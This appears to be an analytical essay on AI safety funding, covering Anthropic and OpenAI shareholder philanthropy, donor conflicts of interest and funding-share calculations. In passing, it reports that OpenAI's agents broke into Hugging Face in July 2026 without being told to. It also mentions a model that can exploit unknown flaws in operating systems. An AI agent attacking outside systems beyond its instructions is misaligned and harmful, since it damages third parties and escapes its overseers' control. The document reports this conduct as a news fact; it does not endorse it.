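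Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, gave a similar figure of roughly $40 billion a year in September, which he compared to four or five Gates Foundations. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that he presented it as a projection that depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public. Only Anthropic has done so. The two forecasts are so close that they can't be counted as independent evidence unless we know how Berger arrived at his. He also runs an organisation that hopes to advise the new donors.

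Ransohoff's figure describes what people intend to give, and it depends on valuations holding. At $87.64 a share, the four Anthropic sources are worth about $263 billion, and the OpenAI Foundation had $167 billion at the end of 2025. The donors would need to spend about 8.6% of this combined $430 billion each year to supply $37 billion. At the 5% that private foundations must pay out, they would supply $21.5 billion, and none of these donors has to meet even that rate. This rough calculation leaves out staff at OpenAI and other AI companies, whose gifts would lower the rate needed.

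The pace of giving matters most for the founders, who have set no schedule. If they spread their $119 billion evenly, they would give about $6 billion a year over 20 years or about $3 billion a year over 40.

Anthropic's donors may be slow to give away their money. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". But he thinks this group may move faster because they believe AI brings both great danger and great promise. David Callahan, the founder of Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people tend to give little at first because they are busy. He expects Anthropic's founders to follow through eventually, since they would otherwise have billions of dollars they have no use for.

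Others question whether so much money can be spent well. Kumar Garg, the president of Renaissance Philanthropy, which connects donors with scientific projects, warned that turning charitable capital into grants is hard and "not an automatic step". Kat Rosqueta, who runs a centre on philanthropy at the University of Pennsylvania, noted that people who have worked hard in one part of the technology industry have seldom had time to study other problems. The philosopher Émile Torres, a critic of effective altruism, thinks donors' values may change as they grow richer.

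Adam Nash, the chief executive of Daffy, disagrees. He expects young AI workers to give quickly because they already see what AI can do, and says they are giving now. His company benefits if they open accounts, but the August donations support his view. Employees gave shares worth at least several hundred million dollars before they could sell most of what they owned. However, a transfer to a donor-advised fund counts as a gift even if the account makes no grants for years, so the August figures are evidence that staff will part with their shares, but little evidence of how soon working charities will benefit.

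The forecasts cover philanthropy of every kind, including global health and animal welfare. If 1% of $37 billion a year went to AI risk, that would be $370 million, nearly as much as Coefficient Giving directed to AI safety in 2025. Even if a forecast is three times too high, there could still be a very large increase in funding for AI risk if the new donors care about it more than most donors do.

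### Why the money rises and falls with AI companies

Investors paid the equivalent of $5.61 for an Anthropic share in March 2025, $25.91 in February 2026 and $58.90 that May. Transformer valued the founders' pledges at $37.8 billion in March 2026. Eight months later they were worth about three times as much, although no founder had promised to give a larger share of their wealth. Tallinn's pledge in ether grew in the same way.

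The share price can also fall quickly. Staff pledges, the company match and the Public Benefit Fund together hold about 1.65 billion shares, so each $1 change in the share price changes their value by about $1.65 billion. A 25-cent change moves it by about as much as Coefficient Giving spent on AI safety in all of 2025. TechCrunch's estimate of $156 billion, made on the first day of trading, had fallen to about $144 billion by the third.

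Donors can end this dependence by selling their shares and holding other investments, but the lock-ups still prevent most of them from doing so. Donors who believe Anthropic is still undervalued may also not want to sell. In early 2026, would-be buyers reportedly struggled to find employees willing to sell.

Stan argues that independent scrutiny of advanced AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". Her example is Redwood Research, a nonprofit that OpenAI asked to investigate after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Redwood has a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Most of Coefficient Giving's money so far has come from Moskovitz's Facebook fortune, so the example supports her argument less than it seems to. Her argument applies better to the grants that would follow if Anthropic and OpenAI shareholders became the main donors.

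The earlier donors also have some financial exposure to Anthropic. Moskovitz, Tuna and Tallinn were early investors. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally. If AI shares fell sharply, several donors who appear separate could have less to give at the same time.

Whether this would harm the field depends on why the shares fell. If AI progress had stalled, some of the dangers would be further away and the field might need less money. But if a competitor had overtaken Anthropic, the risk would be as large as before and there would be less money to reduce it. A serious accident could cut valuations just when governments wanted advice from independent researchers. Grantees can partly protect themselves by asking for several years' money at once while share prices are high.

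### Compared with FTX

The Future Fund's grantees had to worry about repaying their grants. Kaufman told Transformer that gifts of legitimately earned Anthropic shares would not lead to repayment demands, even if the whole AI industry collapsed. This seems right for employees' own gifts, because the shares belonged to the employees and Anthropic's creditors would have no claim on them.

The match is slightly different because the company makes the gift, so the rules that threatened FTX's grantees would apply if Anthropic had been insolvent at the time. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, and its operating business was profitable. It has also promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing in the coming years. That could cause trouble later, but a later failure would not by itself mean that Anthropic was insolvent in October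 2026. Creditors would also struggle to show a loss, since a company that issues new shares gives up no cash that could have gone to them.

FTX's grantees could lose money they had already received. People who count on Anthropic's founders face a different risk, which is that the money may never arrive, and they have no legal claim to it. The founders can withdraw their pledges, the board can decline to enlarge the Public Benefit Fund, and no law requires the holder of a donor-advised fund to recommend a grant this year or next.

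Anthropic's staff are also more than two thousand separate donors, so one person's fraud or change of heart could not stop all their grants in a single week, the way the Future Fund's grants stopped. A collapse in the share price would still shrink every account whose sponsor had not yet sold the shares, and sponsors cannot sell most staff gifts before spring 2027.

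## 2026: which risks lab-equity money may favour or avoid

Most of the new money for AI risk will come from people who own shares in the companies that create the risk. Critics predict that these donors will pay for work that makes AI companies safer without slowing them down, such as evaluations (tests of what a model can do and how it behaves), alignment research and modest regulation. They expect these donors not to fund groups that want AI development to stop.

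### The argument for bias

In March 2026 Transformer suggested that Anthropic's staff would favour alignment researchers, groups that design workable rules, and nonprofits whose evaluations feed into the company's own safety policy. It suggested they would give little to PauseAI, which campaigns for a global pause on the most advanced AI, or to MIRI, which once did mainly technical research and now argues for an international halt. It added that groups that oppose regulation, such as the Abundance Institute, would probably miss out too.

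This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. Transformer quoted a forum commenter who predicted only that donors from the industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". A similar problem arises when a drug company pays the institute that tests its drugs. The institute could lose its income by reporting that a drug is useless, so the problem exists even if the drugs work and the scientists are honest.

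Founders who pledge to give their shares away have less personal reason to protect the share price, but they still have a charitable one. If a new law cut Anthropic's share price by 10%, a founder with 243 million shares would lose about $2.1 billion at the late November price. If the founder gave away the promised 80%, about $1.7 billion of that loss would fall on future grantees. Even a founder with no interest in personal wealth would have a reason to dislike the law, unless it reduced risk by more than $1.7 billion of grants would.

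Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, made a harsher accusation around the end of 2025. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, she wrote that Open Philanthropy had given her nonsensical reasons in 2023 for not exploring a pause, and that its real reason was to serve Anthropic's interests. She gave no evidence of the motive beyond the refusal. Her suspicion had some basis, since Moskovitz and Tuna had invested in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, was married to Anthropic's president.

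If the critics are right, the bias may barely affect how funding is divided among risks. PauseAI US, MIRI and a laboratory that studies alignment are all concerned about losing control of AI, so moving money from the first two to the third would not change misalignment's share of funding. The bias could change the division if it steered donors away from risks that grow with the companies' success, such as the concentration of power in whoever leads in AI.

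### What Karnofsky wrote

Critics often cite Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will handle danger as its models improve. The new version dropped what many readers had understood as a promise to pause if Anthropic could not make its models safe enough. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) gave his own reasons for the change and wrote that he hoped companies would do "more and more risk-reducing things that don't slow them down".

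In context, the sentence is about law. Karnofsky thought governments would find it much easier to require what AI companies already do, so a cheap practice that spreads could later become a legal duty. He wasn't advising donors, but his general approach would affect donations if they adopted it. He wants the most risk reduction "per unit of business pain", and he fears that costly rules with small benefits will cause a backlash. A donor who reasoned this way would fund an evaluator before a campaign to halt AI development.

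A reply beneath *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that appears to be Karnofsky's says the lack of political will to slow AI had counted against his own project and even more against "pause now" movements. In the post itself, though, he wrote that Anthropic might one day be right to pause alone, and he agreed that society cannot leave safety to the companies. One reader was astonished that long replies to the post had ignored Karnofsky's financial interest, since he stands to become very rich through his wife's shares.

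Another passage in the post supports the critics. Anthropic wants outsiders to review its risk reports, and Karnofsky wanted reviewers without even the appearance of a conflict of interest. He expected them to be hard to find, because many Anthropic employees belong to the AI safety community and could become major donors to the nonprofits best able to do the reviews.

### Who has paid for groups that want a halt

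There are few public records of grants to these groups. PauseAI US had three staff and a budget of about $440,000 when Elmore wrote her post, and she hoped to raise $1 million in 2026. Before 2025, individuals gave it money through the funding platform Manifund. The largest gift shown on Manifund's *PauseAI US* page is $90,000, for work in the first half of 2025. Elmore has also named the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as supporters. She told a reader who assumed the group struggled to raise money that it was doing well for its age and had a healthier range of donors than charities that rely on Open Philanthropy.

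MIRI was one of Open Philanthropy's AI grantees in 2019, when it was still mainly a research institute. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators recommended about $1.6 million for it. MIRI's work changed along with its supporter, so the change of supporter is weak evidence that donors became more biased.

Jaan Tallinn's giving complicates the critics' argument. He was an early investor in Anthropic, but he has helped fund both PauseAI US and MIRI through the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

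Evaluators and research groups receive far more than advocacy groups such as PauseAI US. Epoch AI, which takes no position on policy, lists about $48 million from Coefficient Giving since 2022 on its *Funders* page, more than half of it in 2026. The largest grant, $22.7 million in October 2026, is about 50 times PauseAI US's annual budget. Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from a Facebook fortune, so this gap opened before Anthropic's staff could give much. The gap would have to grow as lab-equity money arrives to show that this money has a bias of its own.

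The law may also keep pledged shares away from PauseAI US, even if donors support it. In *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*, Elmore called it a political organisation that many common charitable funders exclude. Donor-advised funds generally give to charities, and Anthropic matches only charitable gifts. The same rules push the money towards research and education and away from all lobbying, including campaigns that Anthropic supports.

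Coefficient Giving and Longview do not appear to have declared any rule against funding groups that want a halt, and Anthropic's founders have not said whom they will fund. But when the company gave to Public First Action, it said that it favoured export controls on AI chips and targeted regulation of the nearest dangers, AI-enabled biological weapons and cyber attacks, which are both forms of misuse. It added that such rules would bring more scrutiny to companies like itself.

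Staff have made similar choices with their own money. According to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*, Anthropic employees gave the most to two candidates, Alex Bores and Scott Wiener, who led the work on AI safety laws in New York and California. Another Anthropic employee, Daniel Ziegler, created a political committee that supports Bores. These donors are willing to see their employer regulated. But the laws mainly require companies to be open about risk and follow their own safety plans, so the gifts also fit the prediction that staff will support rules that don't slow the companies down.

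### Replies to the argument

Anthropic's employees will not give as a bloc, because each holder of a donor-advised fund recommends grants separately. A small minority could change a small field's finances. If 1 in 100 of the roughly 2,650 staff who have pledged shares gave a tenth of an average pledge to charities that want a halt to frontier AI development, such as MIRI, those charities would receive over $20 million before any match. Thousands of donors are also less likely to reject the same areas all at once than a single couple, whose decision ended Good Ventures' funding for whole areas in 2024.

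They could still lean the same way. They share an employer, a social circle and often advisers, and Coefficient Giving hopes to be one of those advisers. Dissenters may also number fewer than 1 in 100.

Many employees of AI companies also signed a letter in July 2026 that asked for ways to pace AI development, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that shareholders want speed above all. But signing a letter is a much smaller commitment than giving money. And if every company slowed down together, Anthropic would not fall behind its rivals, so an employee could sincerely want that and still refuse to fund a campaign aimed at Anthropic.

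Much of the money may go to causes other than AI. Staff who follow GiveWell's advice would fund malaria medicine and bed nets. The philosopher Peter Singer told the Associated Press that the new wealth was a "once-in-a-lifetime kind of opportunity" to reduce extreme poverty, and Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a wild animal welfare charity, expects "quite a bit" of new support for animals, KSL reports. This would limit the amount of money that a bias could affect, but it would not make the share that goes to AI any less biased, and that share could still exceed the field's current funding.

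Moskovitz and Tuna have tried to remove their own conflict of interest by moving their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit in 2025. A spokesperson told the New York Times about the transfer, but the couple have not named the nonprofit. The transfer counters the charge that they protect Anthropic to enrich themselves, but only from 2025, and Elmore's complaint dates from 2023. If their own profit had been the reason for the refusal, one might expect Coefficient Giving to be friendlier to pause campaigns now, but no grant to PauseAI US is publicly known.

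If the nonprofit still holds the shares, a rise in Anthropic's share price also gives it more to spend. It would then share the founders' charitable reason to want a higher price, but not their personal interest in the 20% they keep. Outsiders cannot judge how much this matters without knowing what the nonprofit is, whether it has sold the shares, and who decides its grants.

### What recipients will accept

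The groups that examine AI companies have adopted very different rules about this money.

| Recipient | Money from AI companies | Gifts from their staff | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Refuses, but uses free tokens | Refuses | December 2026 |
| Epoch AI | Accepts payment for work | No bar on its funders page | November 2026 |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | Refuses | Refuses "currently" | March 2026 |
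| Center for AI Safety, FAR AI, MIRI | Unclear | No published rule | March 2026 |

METR, which tests whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, has become stricter about whose money it accepts. Barnes had earlier written in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR was open to gifts from individual lab employees, provided they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half its funding. In March 2026 METR told Transformer that it refused money from AI companies, their executives and the people it worked with directly on major risk decisions, and that in practice it was stricter still. By December, METR's *Why donate?* page ruled out gifts "made by or at the direction of" anyone employed by a frontier AI company.

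The words "at the direction of" matter because a rule against gifts "by" employees might not cover grants from their donor-advised funds. Gifts through pooled funds are harder to exclude. METR lists Longview's pooled funds among its supporters, and Transformer expects Anthropic staff to give through Longview. If an employee gives to one of these funds and Longview then chooses to support METR, the employee has not directed the gift. METR's one-sentence rule also leaves out former employees and investors, who may own as many shares as current staff. One such investor, Tallinn, provides much of the money for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also supports METR.

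METR refuses money from AI companies but accepts free tokens, the units in which companies charge for the use of their models, for its research. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have supplied free tokens and access to their models. Evaluating a company's newest model would be hard without the company's cooperation, so rules about donations cannot remove METR's dependence on the companies.

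Epoch AI, by contrast, has done paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic since 2024. It asks whether it will keep full editorial control over anything it publishes, and it aims to charge at least what industry consultants would, so that donors do not subsidise the companies. It also invests part of its reserves in AI and semiconductor shares, reasoning that these will be worth most in the situations where its work matters most. The investment is sensible as insurance, but it gives an organisation that measures AI progress a financial stake in that progress.

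Company funding can make people doubt research results even if the company does not influence them. OpenAI funded Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and was for a time the only AI company with access to it. Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* concedes that this reduced confidence in OpenAI's results on the benchmark, and that Epoch AI had not disclosed the funding widely enough. Epoch AI promised to own its future benchmarks and offer companies equal access.

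Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should be fairly paid, as they are in larger and older industries. Companies already pay the accountants who audit them, but those accountants work under laws and professional penalties that AI evaluators mostly lack. Leif Wenar, a philosopher at Stanford, told Transformer that evaluators will find competitive pressure hard to resist unless the whole industry is accountable to someone. He was still very enthusiastic about AI staff using their money to improve their industry, which they know better than anyone.

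### The price of refusing

A strict rule against accepting lab-equity money matters little when most donors have no connection to AI companies, but it matters more as that money becomes the main source of funding. For example, a hypothetical evaluator might spend $20 million a year in a field that spends $200 million. If lab staff add $600 million a year and the evaluator accepts none of it, its budget stays the same, but its share of the field's spending falls from 10% to 2.5%. It must also hire from the same small pool of researchers as groups that take the money. Barnes wrote that METR's growth depended on recruiting, and that fundraising limited recruiting because AI companies paid so much.

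As a compromise, a group could cap gifts from lab staff at 50% of its budget, which would still let it double its budget. But if another donor then withdrew $3 million, the group would also have to give up $3 million from lab staff or break its rule.

Older donors could reduce the trade-off by specialising. If Anthropic's staff pay for alignment research, Coefficient Giving can move some of its own money to groups that refuse donations from lab staff or that lab staff would rather not fund. Evaluators with the strictest funding rules would then benefit from lab-equity money without accepting it. This only works if Coefficient Giving keeps the sources separate. Once it pools Anthropic employees' gifts with Good Ventures' money, a grantee that refuses lab money has to ask where each grant came from.

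### Interests, shared beliefs and guesswork

One critic has suggested a forecast, to be checked in 2031, that lab equity will supply over 40% of AI safety nonprofits' funding and that groups recommending binding limits on AI developers will have grown more slowly than the rest. If both came true, the critics would have a good case that something had skewed the field, but the cause would still be unclear. Donors might be protecting their shares, they might not believe in halting AI development, or recipients might have changed their work to please donors. Each explanation calls for different evidence and has a different remedy.

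If donors are protecting the value of their shares, their giving should change when they sell. Anthropic's staff can sell increasing amounts until the middle of 2027, and some will sell far more than others. If those who sell most of their stake become more willing to fund campaigns for a halt, while similar colleagues who keep their shares do not, that would be good evidence that financial interest had held them back. Another sign would be Anthropic shareholders funding critics of OpenAI but not critics of Anthropic, with OpenAI's shareholders doing the reverse. The main obstacle to such tests is that donor-advised funds can make grants without naming the donor. Under its plan for screening gifts above £10,000, PauseAI asks about major financial interests in AI. It would usually accept the money, but would worry about a holding that might push it to target one company and spare another.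 Selling the shares, or letting someone with none choose the grants, would reduce the conflict of interest.

Shared beliefs would produce the same grants even if the donors owned no shares in AI labs. People who think nobody should build advanced AI seldom apply to Anthropic, so its staff were unlikely to favour a halt even before they had shares. In February 2026 nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's AI laboratory combined. Their beliefs can also make choices that benefit them financially seem morally right. Karnofsky argues that the leader in a race can most credibly propose that everyone slow down. Someone who accepts this can think that Anthropic's success makes a later slowdown more likely, and that buying its shares, working there and ignoring PauseAI are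 all good for safety.

One could test whether owning shares affects giving by comparing donors who hold Anthropic shares with people who have similar views on AI risk but own no AI shares. If both groups fund evaluators and avoid PauseAI, the shares are not the cause. A reader of Elmore's post offered an explanation that does not involve shares, saying that people disagree about how the public would receive a pause movement, how much safety work is possible inside the companies, and how likely a catastrophe is. Elmore answered that the disagreement went deeper, because effective altruists assume that safety work requires good relations with the companies. She also complained that they treat anything short of a full international pause as a failure, although a campaign can make milder rules easier to pass.

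No rule about donations would correct this kind of bias. METR refuses money from lab staff, but Ajeya Cotra, who once made Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants, now works there, and one commenter recognised about half its staff from years in the AI safety community. The remedy is donors and evaluators who started from different beliefs. The community has also produced its own critics, though, such as Elmore, who organised effective altruists for a decade before she left to campaign for a pause.

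Recipients can also influence which risks get attention by guessing what donors want. A research group that hopes for Anthropic money might recommend voluntary standards instead of legal limits, or test a rival's model first, without any donor asking. Habryka suspected that Open Philanthropy's staff similarly avoided proposing grants that Moskovitz might dislike. The sign would be a group changing its work before the money arrives. One could compare a group's recommendations from before and after Anthropic's share sale, or see whether groups that accept lab staff's gifts publish fewer unfavourable findings about Anthropic than groups that refuse them. One could also survey researchers anonymously about what they had decided not to write. Donors could discourage the guessing with grants that run for several years and don't depend on results, but a group that expects to apply again would still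 have a reason to avoid displeasing them.

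## How much of the shift the change of donors explains

Grantmakers expected to spend about three times as much on AI safety in 2026 as in 2025, and most of the increase came from organisations that had worked in the field for years. In July 2026 the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* observed that all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation were long-standing, and that AI's new prominence had so far brought in little money from newly persuaded donors. A few newcomers can still greatly change the mix of risks that get funded if they spend very differently from everyone else, so the change of donors may explain much of the shift for one risk and little for another.

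### Totals by donor

| Source of grants | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | no comparable figure | $168M | $351M | over $1B |
| FTX Future Fund | about $32M | closed | closed | closed |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, all causes | unknown | $41M | $35M | $64M |
| Longview Philanthropy | unknown | under $30M | $60M | $200M |
| Macroscopic Ventures | unknown | unknown | $30M | up to $100M |
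| Astralis Foundation | not yet active | unknown | unknown | about $100M |
| OpenAI Foundation | unknown | about $1M | almost nothing | $250M |

The figures in the first row come from Coefficient Giving's September 2026 post, *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. They cover technical safety research, security, and training for people who want to enter the field, but apparently not policy. The 2025 and 2026 figures in the other rows come mainly from the November edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, which calls many of them best guesses. The Future Fund's $32 million includes grants it awarded but may never have paid.

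The gap in 2022 matters because the Future Fund opened and closed that year. The figures in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* imply that Open Philanthropy spent an average of about $48 million a year on AI safety from 2017 to 2023, and that Tallinn's fund spent about $6 million a year before 2023. If 2022 was an average year for both, the Future Fund supplied about 37% of the three funders' money. Its share would have been 52% if Open Philanthropy spent half its average that year, and 24% if Open Philanthropy spent twice its average.

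These shares limit how much the fund's closure could have changed the mix of risks funded. For every 10 points of difference between the fund's misalignment share and that of the other two, the closure changed the overall misalignment share by 2.4 to 5.2 points. Beckstead thought his views and Open Philanthropy's were nearly the same, so the difference was probably small.

### Gaps, double counting and labels

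There are at least four published figures for Coefficient Giving's spending in 2024. Berger gives $46 million for technical safety, which Open Philanthropy had earlier put at roughly $50 million. Longterm Wiki gives $63.6 million, citing the *Overview*. The $168 million in the table also includes security and training. The increase from the *Overview*'s $46 million for 2023 to the $351 million for 2025 is almost eightfold, but some of it comes from the wider definition.

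The organisation's public grant lists lag well behind its decisions. In autumn 2026 the lists for its two relevant funds showed $287 million for the year so far, although it had committed $352 million in August alone. They omitted its largest AI safety grant, $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research group under Geoffrey Irving. The lists also change after the year ends. One fund's 2025 total fell from $97 million to $85 million within two weeks, apparently because staff had moved grants to another year or category.

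Forecasts are even less stable. An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* put Longview's 2026 giving at $350 million and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's at $30 million. By November the estimates were $200 million for Longview and $64 million for the Fund.

Some money appears in more than one row of the *Bulletin*'s table. Coefficient Giving gave $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that has since become a grantmaker with its own row. Lightcone Commons spends money from Tallinn and Moskovitz, who also appear elsewhere in the table. Adding up recipients' announcements instead would also count some money more than once, since several funders often support one group. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and Tallinn's fund among that group's main supporters.

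Sorting by grantmaker also hides who paid. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants nearly doubled in 2026, but Tallinn gave $34.1 million to its main round, about what the fund distributed in all of 2025. The other $29 million came from Moskovitz, who joined as a second funder. The fund's grants grew because Moskovitz began to use other people's evaluators for some of his money, while Tallinn's spending stayed flat.

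Labelling grants by cause introduces smaller errors. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) classified the fund's 89 grantees from their websites. AI received $28.2 million to $30.6 million of the $34.2 million, or 82% to 89%, depending on whether organisations that do several kinds of work were counted as AI. Manifund's database, Trace, covers far more, with *Announcing Trace* reporting $2.8 billion of AI safety funding and over 4,500 grants. But Manifund warns that an AI model assigned most of the cause labels and that some funders' totals are guesses, so the database isn't yet reliable enough to show how a donor divides its money between misuse and misalignment.

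### Societal harms

The data allow a rough calculation of the share of funding that goes to societal harms, because only a few donors pay for that work and they have announced their budgets.

The *Bulletin*'s funders gave about $566 million in 2025. This estimate assumes that none of it went to societal harms, because the *Bulletin* counts only AI safety. In 2026 the same funders, with a few smaller newcomers, expected to give $1,602 million. Coefficient Giving has also added one programme on societal harms, which Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes as a call for $10 million to $30 million of work on how AI will affect health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries. Using the midpoint of $20 million, the older donors' total would be $1,622 million, with 1.2% for societal harms.

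The OpenAI Foundation has announced plans to spend $130 million on resilience and $250 million on jobs, and this calculation uses those figures instead of the *Bulletin*'s estimate. If a quarter of the resilience money goes to work on young people, $282.5 million of the $380 million total, or 74%, is for societal harms.

| | Share of all money, 2025 → 2026 | Part spent on societal harms, 2025 → 2026 |
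|---|---|---|
| Older donors | 100% → 81% | 0% → 1.2% |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0% → 19% | none → 74% |

Societal harms therefore rise from 0% to 15.1% of the total, and the average of the two years is 7.6%. The formula from the first section then gives:

within-donor change = 90.5% × 1.2 = 1.1 points

OpenAI Foundation's arrival = 19% × (74.3 − 7.6) = 12.7 points

older donors' smaller share = −19% × (0.6 − 7.6) = 1.3 points

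The last two lines make up the donor effect, 14.0 of the 15.1 points. The result changes with what one counts.

| What counts as AI-risk funding | Share for societal harms, 2025 → 2026 | Donor effect | Within-donor change |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0% → 15.1% | 14.0 | 1.1 |
| Without the OpenAI Foundation | 0% → 1.2% | 0 | 1.2 |
| Without the foundation's jobs budget | 0% → 3.0% | 1.8 | 1.2 |
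| With Anthropic's gifts for labour research and Public First Action | 0% → 22.4% | 21.3 | 1.1 |
| With the older foundations that worry about societal harms | 8.1% → 19.1% | 10.0 | 1.0 |

The last row includes an assumed $50 million in 2025 and $100 million in 2026 from the foundations behind the 2023 White House pledge and Humanity AI. This money raises the starting share, so the newcomers have less effect.

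New donors explain more than nine-tenths of the shift if jobs count as an AI risk, but there is hardly any shift if jobs are excluded. The jobs budget also has no published timetable, and spreading it over several years would shrink the 2026 figure. The change within older donors stays close to one point in every version of the calculation. Even that may be too high, because Coefficient Giving's call comes from its global health work and might have replaced other health grants instead of AI safety grants.

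### Technical safety research

Nobody publishes the share of each donor's spending that goes to misalignment. The closest available figure is the share that goes to technical safety research, which Coefficient Giving reports for 2024 and 2025. It rose from 27.4% ($46 million of $168 million) in 2024 to 44.7% ($157 million of $351 million) in 2025.

The technical share of the other funders' grants is unknown, but the change of donors can explain only a limited part of the shift. Among the four funders with figures or rough estimates for both years (Coefficient Giving, Tallinn's fund, Longview and the Long-Term Future Fund), Coefficient Giving's share of the combined money rose from 68.9% to 78.5%.

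within-donor change at Coefficient Giving = 73.7% × 17.3 = 12.8 points

donor effect = 9.6% × (36.1 − x)

Here x is the average percentage of the other three funders' money that went to technical research in the two years. Because x must be between 0 and 100, the donor effect is between about +3.5 and −6.2 points. So whatever the other funders did, the changing balance between donors mattered less than Coefficient Giving's own decision. Using $50 million for Coefficient Giving's 2024 technical grants lowers the within-donor change to 11.0 points, which is still larger than the donor effect.

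It is harder to tell how much of the technical research money went to misalignment. About $25 million of the 2024 technical spending went to tests of what AI agents can do, and governments and companies use some of those tests to check whether models could help with cyber attacks or pandemics. If the whole $25 million counts as misuse spending, misalignment received only $21 million in 2024, or 12.5% of the total. Its share would still have risen in 2025 unless more than 70% of that year's technical money also went to misuse. That seems unlikely, but Coefficient Giving has not published how the 2025 money was split.

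Biosecurity spending gives a rough check on funding for misuse risks. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, spent $30 million on biosecurity in 2024 and $65 million in 2025. Its AI spending also more than doubled, so biosecurity's share of the combined total barely changed, from 15% to 16%.

The OpenAI Foundation's arrival could raise or lower technical safety's share of funding. If that share stays at 44.7% among the older donors in 2026 and the foundation spends a quarter of its $130 million for resilience on making models safe, its arrival would lower the overall share by 6.9 points with the jobs budget included, or by 1.5 points without it. But the foundation has also approved nearly $300 million of grants with no published theme. If all of that went to alignment research, its arrival would raise the share by about 1.2 points.

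### Old donors who changed their spending

Coefficient Giving's move into technical research is the clearest case against explaining the shift by a change of donors, since most of the money came from Good Ventures in both years. Its staff attributed the move to better models, which had made this research more useful, and this reason can be checked. They said they had been slow to respond, partly because earlier technical grants had disappointed them. By early 2025, according to Berger, researchers were shorter of money and colleagues than of promising lines of work. The team published a detailed list of topics it would fund, simplified its approvals and made more than 200 grants.

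However, the programme's management had also changed. Ajeya Cotra had moved to other work within Open Philanthropy, and Peter Favaloro took over technical grants in late 2024 after the organisation failed to find a senior outsider. The new argument, the new manager and the extra staff arrived at about the same time, so their effects cannot be separated using the totals.

Berger himself changed his mind. He had spent most of his career at Coefficient Giving on global health, and *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) describes him as somewhat sceptical at first of its interest in AI risk. In his March 2026 letter, Berger wrote that he had begun each of the last few years half expecting AI progress to slow, but that it had not, and that people who expected powerful AI soon had predicted events much better than he had. He cited METR's measurements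 of how long a task AI models can complete and Epoch AI's index of their capabilities. Coefficient Giving had paid for much of Epoch AI's work, so it had helped fund some of the evidence that persuaded its chief executive.

Tallinn's fund moved in the same direction without a new donor. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* says that the fund's recent rounds went overwhelmingly to AI, while earlier rounds gave more to nuclear risk and general resilience against catastrophes. It attributes the shift to progress in AI, but presents the trend as an impression and doesn't give equally detailed figures for earlier years.

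Policy work has also grown at a donor that stayed the same, Open Philanthropy, which is now called Coefficient Giving. In 2024 its governance team issued its first call for proposals, on six subjects. In 2026 it hired Caleb Watney to run its US policy grants, previously part of Luke Muehlhauser's wider portfolio, and reported that he was recruiting his own team. It does not publish a total for policy spending, so the evidence is about staff more than money. In October 2026 it announced that by default it gives its shares in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no financial interest in firms its policy grants might affect.

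New donors can also lead an existing donor to give more. Coefficient Giving gave two main reasons for expanding its AI grants in 2026. Powerful AI might arrive sooner than its staff had thought, and a wave of new philanthropy might be coming, which organisations would need time to hire and plan for to use well. The formula attributes none of this growth to the new donors, who had hardly begun to give. Grantees that limit the share of their funding that comes from one source can also accept more from Good Ventures when a new donor gives them money.

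### After the break-in at Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 should have been a good test of whether evidence moves donors. OpenAI's agents attacked an outside company without being told to, which is much closer to the danger misalignment researchers had described than anything ChatGPT did.

Coefficient Giving had already decided on most of its expansion by then. In March, Berger warned that its AI grants might not increase dramatically that year. By May, Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, expected Good Ventures to make about $1 billion of AI grants in 2026, roughly the figure that Coefficient Giving still gave in September. He opened with a different event, Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system. The announcement may have helped raise the budget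 between March and May, though Muehlhauser was writing a job advertisement and had reason to stress urgency.

Redwood Research, which helped to investigate the break-in, then received a commitment of more than $70 million over two years. Coefficient Giving mentions the investigation and the grant together but does not claim that one led to the other. Stan reported a $36 million grant days earlier, which could be one year's share of the same money. The investigation may have strengthened Redwood's case, but Coefficient Giving had supported the group since its early days and already favoured it.

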